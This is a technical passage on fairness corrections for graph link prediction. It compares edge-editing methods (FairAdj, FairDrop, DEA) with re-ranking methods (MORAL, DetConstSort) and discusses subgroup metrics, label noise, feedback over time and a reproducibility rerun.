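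FairAdj does even worse on other measures. Mixing random decisions into a plain GNN's predictions until its accuracy matched FairAdj's would have cut the equalised-odds gap from 8.3 to about 2 points, but FairAdj's gap was 8.5. It would also have cut the gap in how much each continent takes part in the predicted links from 27.7 to about 7 points, compared with 18.4 for FairAdj.

The same calculation is useful for the citation networks. On Citeseer, FairAdj's gap of 31.0 points is well below the coin-toss gap of 38.9. On Cora, FairAdj's gap is 32.3 and the coin-toss gap is 37.6, so lost accuracy alone could account for three quarters of FairAdj's 21-point reduction. On PubMed, FairAdj's gap of 28.9 is slightly larger than the coin-toss gap of 27.5.

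The cause of FairAdj's collapse on DBLP is unclear. The network has no node features, so Spinelli and colleagues used the eigenvectors of its Laplacian, which describe each author's position in the network. The plain GNN worked well with these inputs, so the missing features can't be the whole explanation. The plain GNN also had four layers on DBLP, while FairAdj's standard base model has two. The fairness steps may not be the cause either, because the AUC was about the same with 5 steps per round (57.0%) as with 20. Running FairAdj with no fairness steps would show whether the base model fails on its own. The same type of base model reached an AUC of 90.8% on DBLP in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so it can work on this kind of data.

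### There is little skew to remove

The Facebook network has the opposite problem. Its parity gap was already tiny, and the correction did harm without any benefit to offset it.

| Measure on Facebook | Plain GNN | Random dropping | FairDrop | DEA with CovM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 90.8% | 87.7% | 87.7% | 93.5% |
| Parity gap | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Participation gap | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
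| Subgroup gap | 7.5 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 6.1 |
| Subgroup ΔEO | 5.6 | 11.7 | 10.1 | 2.9 |

Compared with the plain GNN, FairDrop lowered the parity gap by only 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs, and reduced AUC by three points. The other three gaps all grew. Random dropping increased them slightly more, so the harm probably comes from losing edges and not from favoring cross-gender ones. FairDrop has the smallest parity gap of the four and DEA the largest, but DEA is the best on the other three gaps.

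If there are two genders and the parity gap is small but the subgroup gap is larger, same-gender pairs must score higher than cross-gender pairs for one gender and lower for the other, so the two differences nearly cancel. FairDrop can't correct this kind of imbalance.

A gap this small is also hard to distinguish from chance. If the test set has one non-edge for each of its roughly 17,600 friendships, and about half of these pairs are same-gender, an unbiased predictor would still show an average gap of about 0.4 points.

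Before editing a network, a designer can shuffle the group labels among its members many times and recalculate the skew each time. If the real skew lies within the range of the shuffled ones, there is nothing to correct. Even in the small network of eight people, the real skew is distinguishable from those produced by other groupings. Of the 35 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, only the actual division leaves a single cross-group friendship.

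The test should also establish whether links are mostly within groups or across them. *Recommendation Fairness in Social Networks Over Time* (2024) found in simulations that encouraging cross-group connections made recommendations fairer in homophilic networks, while encouraging same-group connections made them fairer in networks where people mostly connect across groups. FairDrop would be the wrong correction for the second kind of network because it favors cross-group edges.

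### The average improves but a subgroup does not

On Cora, DEA with the CovM penalty cut the equalised-odds gap between same-topic and cross-topic pairs from 34.8 to 16.5 points. When each combination of topics counted as its own group, the gap stayed at 100 points. It was also 100 with random dropping and FairDrop, and 98.3 with FairAdj.

A gap of 100 points means that the predictor selected every pair of one type and none of another, among either the real edges or the non-edges. This can happen by chance when some types have very few test pairs. Suppose a perfectly fair predictor has an 80% chance of finding each real edge, whatever its type, and ten types have only one test edge each. The chance that it misses at least one of those ten edges is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The true positive rate is then 0% for that type and 100% for any type whose single edge it found.

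The plain GNN's results on all five networks fit this explanation. The middle column shows the number of hidden edges, 20% of the total, divided by the number of types.

| Network | Types of pair | Test edges per type | Subgroup ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 3 | about 5,900 | 5.6 |
| PubMed | 6 | about 1,500 | 26.2 |
| DBLP | 15 | 93 | 96.5 |
| Cora | 28 | 57 | 100.0 |
| Citeseer | 21 | 35 | 71.4 |

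Citeseer has fewer edges per type than Cora but a smaller gap, so the gap depends on more than the number of edges. Citeseer's citations are spread more evenly between same-topic and cross-topic pairs, which probably leaves fewer types almost empty.

Cora's subgroup ΔEO therefore can't show whether a method helped. The subgroup parity gap is more informative because it also counts non-edges, so each type has a larger sample. DEA reduced this gap from 88.3 to 67.6 points, while it was 89.4 with FairDrop.

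FairAdj is a clearer example of an improved average that hides harm. At T₂ = 20 on Cora, it cut the equalised-odds gap between same-topic and cross-topic pairs from 34.8 to 15.8 points. But when the same pairs are grouped by the topics they involve, the gap rose from 17.7 to 41.4 points. This grouping has only seven types, averaging several hundred edge ends each, so small samples are a less likely explanation.

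A margin of error for each edge type helps distinguish a real failure from noise in a small sample. If the true positive rate is 80%, its standard error is about 13 points with 10 edges and 4 points with 100. Types with too few edges need more data, for example by combining several test splits. Merging them into larger types could also help, but it may hide the disparity being measured.

A group's average can also hide differences between its members. In the network of eight people, on average 92% of a person's friends share their nationality, compared with 58% of the people two steps away and none of those three steps away. The parity gap combines all these distances. In *k-hop Fairness*, Marey and colleagues found that predictors tend to reproduce a network's bias at each distance, and that rewiring a graph to reduce the bias at one distance affects the bias at others. An edit that makes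 suggestions of friends of friends fairer could therefore make more distant suggestions less fair. Measuring the bias at each distance separately, before and after the edit, would show whether this has happened.

### The bias does not come from homophily

Two networks can be equally homophilic and still give people different access to the other group. Suppose the eight people form a tenth friendship. If Ana befriends Fay, Cal is on average 3.5 steps from the other group's members. If Cal befriends Gus instead, Cal's average is 2 steps. Both networks have eight same-group and two cross-group edges, so measures of homophily that count edges give them the same value. FairDrop would also delete edges from both at the same rates.

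*Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* investigates how much such differences matter. Marey and colleagues measured homophily by assortativity, along with 13 other properties, such as differences between the groups in number of connections, closeness to everyone else, and flow of information. To vary these properties, they generated artificial networks that grow one person at a time. In the basic version, each existing person has a weight equal to their number of connections, plus eʰ − 1 if they belong to the newcomer's group, where h controls homophily. The chance that the newcomer connects to them is proportional to this weight. With h = 2, a person with 10 connections has a weight of 16.4 for newcomers from the same group and 10 for others. For a person with 100 connections, the weights are 106.4 and 100, so homophily hardly affects whether newcomers connect to the most popular people.

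They adapted the generator to three real networks: US political blogs, Facebook friendships and co-authorships in the French research archive HAL. For each, they created 1,024 artificial networks that varied in homophily and relative group size, and trained ordinary link predictors on them.

A statistical model using the 14 properties explained more than 90% of the variation in these predictors' fairness in every case. Assortativity alone explained 81% to 97% as much as the full model did. Homophily was therefore usually the main factor, but in the friendship networks, the parity gap of a GNN depended most on how mixed people's own circles of friends were.

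Marey and colleagues then tested six fairness methods, including FairAdj and DeBayes but not FairDrop, on 256 networks of each kind. Fairness varied much more between networks than accuracy did. In the co-authorship networks, the main obstacle was the distance between the two genders. The researchers judged that only DeBayes brought a real improvement there and that FairAdj lost accuracy unnecessarily.

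Finally, after they controlled for assortativity, the parity gap still tended to be larger when well-connected people were concentrated in one group, when the groups differed in how mixed their circles were, or when information flowed unevenly. For the gap on real edges, the direction of these relationships depended on the method and the network.

These results show that homophily is not enough to predict fairness, but they are less precise about what else matters. Only homophily and relative group size varied within each family of networks, so we should expect 14 properties to predict the outcome well. For the same reason, the effects that remain when homophily is constant may largely reflect relative group size. Marey and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis is not fully causal.

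A designer can look for other causes before choosing a method. In the HAL network, assortativity is only 0.10, but the two genders average 6.5 and 5.7 co-authors. Dividing the difference by the overall average of 6.1 gives a disparity of 0.13. If a predictor favours people with many connections, this difference alone can put the gender with fewer co-authors at a disadvantage. The designer can test for this by comparing scores only among pairs with similar numbers of connections. If the gap between the groups disappears, deleting same-group edges is the wrong remedy.

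### The network changes after deployment

A correction that works on a fixed network may not last once people start accepting suggestions. Perez and colleagues model this with a Hawkes process, in which each interaction temporarily makes similar ones more likely. For every pair of groups, a baseline rate μ represents people's own tendency to interact. Every interaction then adds a boost α to the rate, which fades over time. If we measure time so that the boost fades at rate 1, each interaction triggers α more on average, and each of those triggers α more. The long-run rate is therefore

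λ = μ / (1 − α),

as long as α is below 1.

Suppose the baseline rate of interactions is 0.6 within groups and 0.4 between them, so that without reinforcement 60% of interactions would be within groups. If α is 0.5 within groups and 0.2 between them, the long-run rates are 1.2 and 0.5, and 71% of interactions are within groups. Reinforcement by the network and its recommendations accounts for the extra 11 points. Perez and colleagues include constraints on people's lives in the baseline, so the other 60% is not necessarily a free choice.

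One study simulated 300 people in three groups. Their network first grew without a predictor, and then a predictor began to suggest connections. One version of the experiment left the predictor unchanged, and the other retrained it halfway through on the network it had helped to create. CrossWalk guides random walks across group boundaries, and UGE trains a GNN to keep group information out of its vectors.

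| Method | Within-group share, fixed model | Within-group share, retrained | Parity gap, fixed model | Parity gap, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GNN | 75% | 80% | 37 | 43 |
| CrossWalk | 73% | 81% | 35 | 43 |
| UGE | 68% | 71% | 24 | 31 |
| Plain node2vec | 63% | 65% | 20 | 20 |
| DeBayes | 64% | 63% | 18 | 18 |
| FairDrop | 63% | 61% | 17 | 17 |

Retraining made the plain GNN more biased, as well as two of the four fairness methods, CrossWalk and UGE. The other two, FairDrop and DeBayes, remained stable. But plain node2vec, which has no fairness correction, did almost as well as FairDrop, so some of FairDrop's advantage over the plain GNN may come from its underlying model.

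Perez and colleagues warn that FairDrop strengthens the boosts between groups, which could eventually make cross-group interactions grow out of control, and they recommend monitoring for this. Their simulation does not seem close to that point. Runaway growth requires an α of at least 1, and in the first period they analysed, the largest estimated α was 0.53 for FairDrop and 0.69 for the plain GNN.

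In the model, a one-time repair that changes only past interactions has a temporary effect, because the long-run rates depend only on μ and α, not on where the network starts. The effect fades at a rate of 1 − α. With α = 0.5, half of it disappears in 1.4 units of time, where one unit is the time a boost takes to fade by 63%. With α = 0.9, this takes 6.9 units. In practice a repair may last longer, because friendships in an adjacency matrix do not fade as the boosts do. But only a continuing change to the recommendations, or to people's own tendencies, can alter the long-run result.

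Feedback can also help a correction. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (2022) mentions earlier research on music recommendation in which a correction for gender fairness set off a positive feedback loop.

An operator should measure recent interactions separately from the whole history to notice changes early. If 60% of the first 10,000 interactions were within groups and 80% of the next 1,000 are, the overall figure rises only to 62%. Keeping an uncorrected predictor running for some users as a comparison also helps. In all the datasets in *Recommendation Fairness in Social Networks Over Time*, minorities grew, homophily fell and every algorithm's recommendations became fairer over time. On such a network, an operator who only compared results before and after a correction could credit it with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

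### Group labels are missing or wrong

Most fair GNNs need everyone's group label during training. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2025) calls this impractical in most socially sensitive applications, for privacy, legal or regulatory reasons. The survey *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning* (2025) points out that missing labels also make the result hard to check. Neither Spinelli and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested their methods with missing or deliberately wrong labels, so the effect on edge dropping and reweighting has to be inferred from how the methods work.

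Random errors in group labels make a system look fairer than it is. Suppose there are two groups, half of all pairs are same-group, and each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The measured parity gap is then the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2e)². With one wrong label in ten, a true gap of 20 points appears as 12.8. The same factor weakens FairDrop's correction, so the designer corrects too little and underestimates the gap that remains.

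A common solution is to guess the missing labels. *FairGU* (2026), for example, trains a GNN on the features and connections of people whose group is known, then uses its predictions as labels for everyone. But in a homophilic network, the GNN learns that people usually belong to the same group as their friends, so it is most likely to misclassify people with many friends in the other group.

These people's edges matter most for the correction. Suppose someone has five friends, three of them in the other group, and the model wrongly assigns this person to that group. The three cross-group edges then count as same-group, so with δ = 0.25, FairDrop keeps each of them in only 25% of the copies instead of 75%. The network also appears more segregated than it is, which could lead a designer to apply a stronger correction.

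Guessing labels also raises an ethical problem. *FairGE* (2026) notes that it can reconstruct information that people deliberately withheld. Some newer methods avoid guessing, and *Grad2Fair* (2026) looks for a substitute in the gradients of misclassified examples. These alternatives do not directly show which edges join two groups, information that FairDrop requires.

Even published evaluations use approximate labels. Marey and colleagues inferred the gender of HAL researchers from their names. Perez and colleagues used an algorithm to find communities of accounts that often retweeted each other in a German Twitter network of 70,384 accounts, then labelled these communities left-wing or right-wing. They call these labels a reductive proxy for political orientation. Using the labels to measure polarisation is also partly circular, because communities found this way have mostly internal connections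 by construction. The high polarisation they measured is therefore weak evidence of how much people's politics shaped the network.

A designer who has reliable labels for some users can hide some of those labels, guess them, and compare the errors for people with many cross-group friends against the errors for people with few. The designer can also change 5% or 10% of the known labels and repeat the whole procedure to see how sensitive the correction is to labeling errors. If the conclusion changes, the labels are not good enough to support it.

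### A diagnostic table

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The parity gap and AUC both fall sharply | The predictor is close to random | Compare the gap with the coin-toss gap at the same accuracy, and run the method with its correction switched off |
| The parity gap barely changes and AUC falls | There was little skew to remove | Shuffle the group labels before editing, and check the direction of the skew |
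| The parity gap falls but a subgroup gap stays near 100 or grows | Harm to one group, or too few test pairs | Report the number of pairs and a margin of error for every type |
| Bias remains although the edges are well mixed | Differences in connections, distance or group size | Compare pairs with similar numbers of connections, and measure each distance separately |
| Bias returns after launch or retraining | Accepted suggestions reinforce the old pattern | Track recent interactions, and keep an uncorrected predictor for comparison |
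| Results change when some labels change | Missing or wrong group labels | Test guesses against known labels, especially for people with many cross-group friends |

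## Correcting the ranking instead of the graph

A site can also leave the network unchanged, let a model score the candidate pairs, and correct the order of the suggestions before anyone sees them. This is called re-ranking or post-processing. It directly changes the mix of links that people see, whereas editing the graph changes that mix only through the trained model. MORAL, a re-ranking method designed for links, comes from the paper by Mattos and colleagues that proposed NDKL for link prediction.

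### One predictor per type of pair, then a merge

With two groups, A and B, MORAL trains a separate GNN on each type of edge: A–A, A–B and B–B. Each GNN ranks the candidate pairs of its own type. As the section on edge dropping showed, a single GNN may have to give Dan and Ben the same score as Dan and Fay. MORAL uses different models to score those two pairs.

The second stage merges the three lists. At each position, it takes three steps.

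1. Take the best remaining pair of each type.
2. For each of these pairs, calculate the mix of types that the list would have if that pair came next.
3. Add the pair whose mix has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target mix.

Suppose the target is 50% A–A, 20% A–B and 30% B–B. The best six A–A pairs score between 0.88 and 0.95, the best A–B pair scores 0.70, and the best two B–B pairs score 0.80 and 0.75. Sorting by score would put the six A–A pairs at the top, but the merge gives a different list.

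| Position | Divergence if A–A is next | If A–B is next | If B–B is next | Pair added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 1.609 | 1.204 | A–A (0.95) |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.458 | 0.255 | B–B (0.80) |
| 3 | 0.227 | 0.070 | 0.397 | A–B (0.70) |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.239 | 0.138 | A–A (0.93) |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.107 | 0.026 | B–B (0.75) |
| 6 | 0.005 | 0.070 | 0.090 | A–A (0.91) |

MORAL uses the scores only to choose among pairs of the same type, such as A–A. As long as no type runs out of candidates, the order of the types depends only on the target, so it can be worked out before training a model. When the mix requires an A–B pair, MORAL adds the best remaining one, even if it is a poor suggestion. Mattos and colleagues deliberately put fairness before accuracy, and they mention that a designer could instead minimise a weighted sum of the two.

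Training a separate model for each type is the more demanding stage. In the network of eight people, the A–B model would have only one friendship to learn from. The number of models also grows quickly with the number of groups. Oldenburg and colleagues divided the people in a credit network into as many as ten age groups, which required 55 models. Precision stayed between 0.97 and 1.00, but the mix became harder to control. Mattos and colleagues trained one model for each of Cora's seven topics instead of one for each pair of topics.

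The project page by Mattos and colleagues describes MORAL as ensuring fairness without retraining the base model. The merge needs no retraining, since it could in principle take its three lists from any existing predictor, but the three separate models have to be trained. Unlike the published algorithm, the code on the page draws the type of pair for each position at random, with probabilities that bring the totals to the target by the end of the list. With the target above, one in twelve lists of ten pairs would begin with three A–A pairs.

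MORAL produces one list for the whole network, while a site shows each person their own suggestions. If 100 suggested links match the target and each goes to both people, members of A receive 120 suggestions, 20 of them cross-group, but all 20 could go to a handful of people. An operator who wants every member to see a mixed list would have to run the merge separately for each person.

### DetConstSort and the LinkedIn trial

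*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes several simpler re-rankers for LinkedIn's recruiter search tool. One of them, DetConstSort, sets a minimum number of pairs of each type for every position in the list. The minimum is the type's target share of the links up to that position, rounded down. In the example, the first four links must include at least two A–A pairs and one B–B pair. Whenever a minimum rises, DetConstSort adds the highest-scoring remaining pair of that type to the end of the list. It then moves the new pair up past lower-scoring ones, as long as none of them drops below the last position its own minimum allows.

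For the six links above, DetConstSort returns A–A, A–A, A–A, B–B, A–B, B–B. MORAL selects the same links, but DetConstSort puts the three with the highest scores first. NDKL, which is zero when the mix matches the target at every position, is 0.48 for this list, 0.27 for MORAL's and 0.69 for six A–A pairs. DetConstSort therefore stays closer to the original order than MORAL but matches the target less closely. It also compares scores between types, so a score must mean the same thing for every type.

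LinkedIn deployed an even simpler version, DetGreedy, which fills one position at a time and never revises earlier choices. Geyik and colleagues prove that it always meets the minimums with up to three types but can miss them with four or more. In link prediction, three groups of people already produce six types of pair, so this guarantee does not apply. DetConstSort meets the minimums for any number of types, as long as there are enough candidates.

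In a three-week trial in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of users, LinkedIn gave half of its recruiters search results re-ranked to match the gender mix of all the candidates who met their search criteria. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered positively changed significantly, and LinkedIn then extended the system to all recruiters. Unlike the experiments on editing edges, the trial measured how users responded to a corrected ranking, although it ranked people instead of links.

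Geyik and colleagues also give practical reasons for correcting the output. The same re-ranker works with any model, and it can run after the site has applied its other rules, such as removing candidates who already work at the recruiter's company. If a designer corrects only the model, such a rule can bring the skew back later.

### The original comparison and the rerun

Mattos and colleagues compared MORAL with nine other methods on six networks. MORAL had the lowest NDKL on all six. FairLP, which changes the graph before training, had higher precision than MORAL (the share of the top 1,000 pairs that are real edges) on the three smallest networks, but it ran out of memory on the other three.

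In August 2026, Oldenburg and colleagues published a rerun of MORAL and three of the nine competing methods. Each cell in the table gives precision, then NDKL.

| Method | Facebook: original | Facebook: rerun | German: original | German: rerun | NBA: original | NBA: rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairAdj | 0.42 / 0.10 | 0.94 / 0.02 | 0.54 / 0.10 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.50 / 0.11 | 0.52 / 0.04 |
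| Fairwalk | 0.96 / 0.06 | 0.92 / 0.02 | 0.94 / 0.11 | 0.85 / 0.03 | 0.55 / 0.06 | 0.53 / 0.03 |
| DetConstSort | 0.00 / 0.15 | 0.97 / 0.02 | 0.55 / 0.04 | 0.95 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.09 | 0.75 / 0.01 |
| MORAL | 0.95 / 0.04 | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.96 / 0.03 | 0.95 / 0.01 | 0.80 / 0.02 | 0.75 / 0.01 |

MORAL's results held up, but its advantage over FairAdj nearly disappeared on two of the three networks. On German, which links similar credit applicants, FairAdj was more precise than MORAL and had the same NDKL. On Facebook, FairAdj was slightly worse on both measures. FairAdj did badly only on the NBA network, where its precision was close to the 0.5 that random guessing would achieve if the test had one non-edge for every edge. Oldenburg and colleagues conclude that correcting the ranking works better than intervening during training, but the results on German do not support this.

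Some of the original figures should have raised suspicion, such as DetConstSort's precision of 0.00 on Facebook, which means that none of its top 1,000 pairs was a real edge. A ranking can only be that wrong if it contains a lot of information about which pairs are real, so the most likely cause is an error such as reading the scores in reverse.

Oldenburg and colleagues found several faults in the released code, including the two errors in its fairness measures mentioned earlier:

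- Its target mix came from single people, which gives half and half in the network of eight people, however many friendships are cross-group.
- Its parity gap used the group at only one end of each edge, so a completely segregated list could have a gap of zero.
- Its merge used counts of each type instead of shares. This may matter less than the other faults. If the code simply put counts into the divergence formula, the values would change but the same type would still have the lowest one at each position.
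- It did not include the code for NDKL or for dividing the edges into training and test sets. Mattos and colleagues supplied their NDKL code on request, and it contained a normalisation step that their paper does not mention.

None of these faults can explain why FairAdj's precision on Facebook rose from 0.42 to 0.94, because the first three do not affect FairAdj's ranking and the last concerns missing code. The rise is probably due to the training settings or the choice of test pairs. Oldenburg and colleagues say they chose whatever gave the best results where the original set-up was ambiguous. The original comparison probably used a poorly tuned FairAdj.

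The other six rivals have not had the same check, so their figures in the original table deserve caution. *Reproducibility Study Of Learning Fair Graph Representations Via Automated Data Augmentations* (2024) had separately examined one of them, GraphAIR. It fully confirmed two of the three original claims about GraphAIR, all of which concern node classification, and partly confirmed the third. When it extended GraphAIR to link prediction, the trade-off between accuracy and parity between same-group and cross-group links was comparable to that of other methods.

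MORAL's lead over DetConstSort on fairness is uncertain, because the rerun's version of DetConstSort probably departed from the published algorithm or used a different target. DetConstSort's minimums limit how far the mix can drift from the target. With three types and 1,000 positions, they keep AWRF, the measure based on total attention, below about 0.03. Yet the rerun reports an AWRF of about 0.12 for DetConstSort on both Pokec networks, and only 0.03 for the same scores before any re-ranking. MORAL and DetConstSort had identical precision to two decimal places on all six networks.

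In both studies, FairAdj ran out of memory on Credit, which has 30,000 people, and on both Pokec networks. A table of scores for every pair in Credit takes up 3.6 gigabytes, so FairAdj must have needed many such tables at once to run out of memory on the A100 processors used for the rerun. The problem looks like a limit of the implementation. The average dot product between two groups equals the dot product of their average vectors, so the fairness step could calculate its gap from those averages without a table of pairs, and the prediction step could use a sample of pairs. Neither study tried these changes. MORAL's models fitted in memory and took about two and a quarter hours to train on Pokec-n.

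### How much skew there was to correct

The NDKL values in the rerun are all low, partly because the matched non-edges described earlier gave the test pairs the same mix as the target. A random order of these pairs would have an NDKL of about 0.02 on Facebook. Most methods scored between 0.01 and 0.03, so they had little skew to remove.

Oldenburg and colleagues also measured the output of MORAL's three models before and after the merge. Across eight networks, the merge reduced average NDKL from 0.020 to 0.007 and average AWRF from 0.026 to 0.002. These are large relative reductions, but the starting value was already close to that of a random order. On a real site, where the candidates are all the unconnected pairs, the skew before re-ranking could be much larger.

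MORAL's NDKL was identical in every run to four decimal places, because the merge always puts the types in the same order for a given target. The first position contributes most to the score, and the divergence there is small when one type dominates the target. Across the eight networks, MORAL's NDKL fell without exception as the share of the most common type rose, from 0.0084 on Facebook (44%) to 0.0038 on Credit (87%). The score therefore reflects the network's mix of types and is almost no use for judging the predictors.

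The same arithmetic probably explains why, in tests on artificial networks, NDKL was highest when about 60% of the edges were within groups. Oldenburg and colleagues generated networks of 1,000 people, varying the homophily of the majority and the minority separately and making the minority between 5% and 50% of the population. They attribute the peak to the variety of possible rankings at medium homophily, and recommend that audits begin with medium-homophily networks. But the first position contributes most when the three types are equally common, which means two thirds of the edges are within groups. The peak may therefore be a poor guide to where real rankings are most skewed.

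In these tests, precision tended to fall as homophily rose. Oldenburg and colleagues attribute this to the separate models having fewer edges of some types to learn from. MORAL's predictions are therefore likely to be weakest for cross-group pairs in segregated networks, where a designer may most want good cross-group suggestions. Precision was also much lower than on the real networks, probably because the artificial people had random features.

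### When success looks like failure

NDKL with the existing mix as its target penalises extra cross-group links, so a method can score worse for achieving its aim. FairAdj, by Li and colleagues, aims for parity, which usually requires more of these links in a segregated network. On German, 20% of the edges are cross-group. If a method doubled this share to 40% throughout the ranking and reduced the other two types of edge in proportion, its NDKL would be about 0.10, roughly ten times MORAL's. FairAdj has the same score in the original comparison, so we can't tell from that score alone whether it failed or mixed the groups more than the target allowed.

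The rerun could not settle this because its test candidates had the same mix of pair types as the network. In that case, selecting every type at the same rate also preserves the network's mix. The two aims differ on a real site with a segregated network, where cross-group pairs are more common among the candidates than among the edges.

MORAL and DetConstSort accept any target, so a designer can also use them to change the mix. But with a more ambitious target, good candidates soon run out. If the target for the eight people is the mix of their unconnected pairs (79% cross-group), the merge has to add a fifth cross-group pair by the seventh position. Only four cross-group pairs score above zero with the simple scores from the first section, so the choice of the fifth would be arbitrary. Repairing the graph can raise the scores of the remaining pairs, but it adds no evidence that the two people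 in each pair would get along.

### Choosing where to intervene

| Situation | More suitable approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The designer cannot retrain the model | Re-ranking | It needs only the scores and the groups |
| Several teams will reuse the node vectors | Changing the graph or the training | Re-ranking leaves the group signal in the vectors |
| The site may use groups in training but not for individual suggestions | Changing the graph or the training, except *FairProp* | Re-ranking needs both people's groups for every suggestion |
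| The aim is to avoid amplifying the present mix | Re-ranking with the existing mix as target | It controls the mix at every position |
| The aim is to change the mix, and good cross-group candidates exist | Re-ranking with a more mixed target | The designer sets the mix directly |
| The aim is to change the mix, but cross-group scores are poor | Changing the graph or the training, with a separate check of cross-group accuracy | Re-ranking cannot improve the scores |

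Re-ranking also allows one model to serve several purposes. A site could address Subramonian's objection to parity by using a mixed target for job contacts and leaving friend suggestions as they are, or by letting people choose. Editing the graph would require a separate training run for each version.

If a site does not know people's groups, guessing them is risky. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, ran DetConstSort on rankings of chess players, company founders and show jumpers, using software that inferred race and gender from names or photographs. On the chess ranking, using one name-based system's labels made the result less fair than not re-ranking. The system labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and Hispanic men ended up less represented than before the correction. The usefulness scores barely changed, so an operator who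 monitored only those would have missed the loss of fairness.

This problem is worse for links because each pair depends on two labels. With two groups and one label in ten wrong, the site would assign about 18% of cross-group pairs and 19% of same-group pairs to the wrong type. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred groups in fair ranking unless the inferences are extremely accurate. *Fair Graph Machine Learning Under Adversarial Missingness Processes* (2026) proposes filling in missing group labels during training with the values that make fairness hardest to achieve. Lina and Silva tested this on classifiers, so it is unclear how well it would work for link prediction.

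A site with reliable labels and access to training can combine the two approaches. Geyik and colleagues regard re-ranking as a fail-safe that complements corrections to the data or the model. In link prediction, a designer could first use DEA or FairAdj to improve the scores of cross-group pairs and then set the final mix with a merge like MORAL's. The experiments on MORAL and FairAdj did not test this combination.
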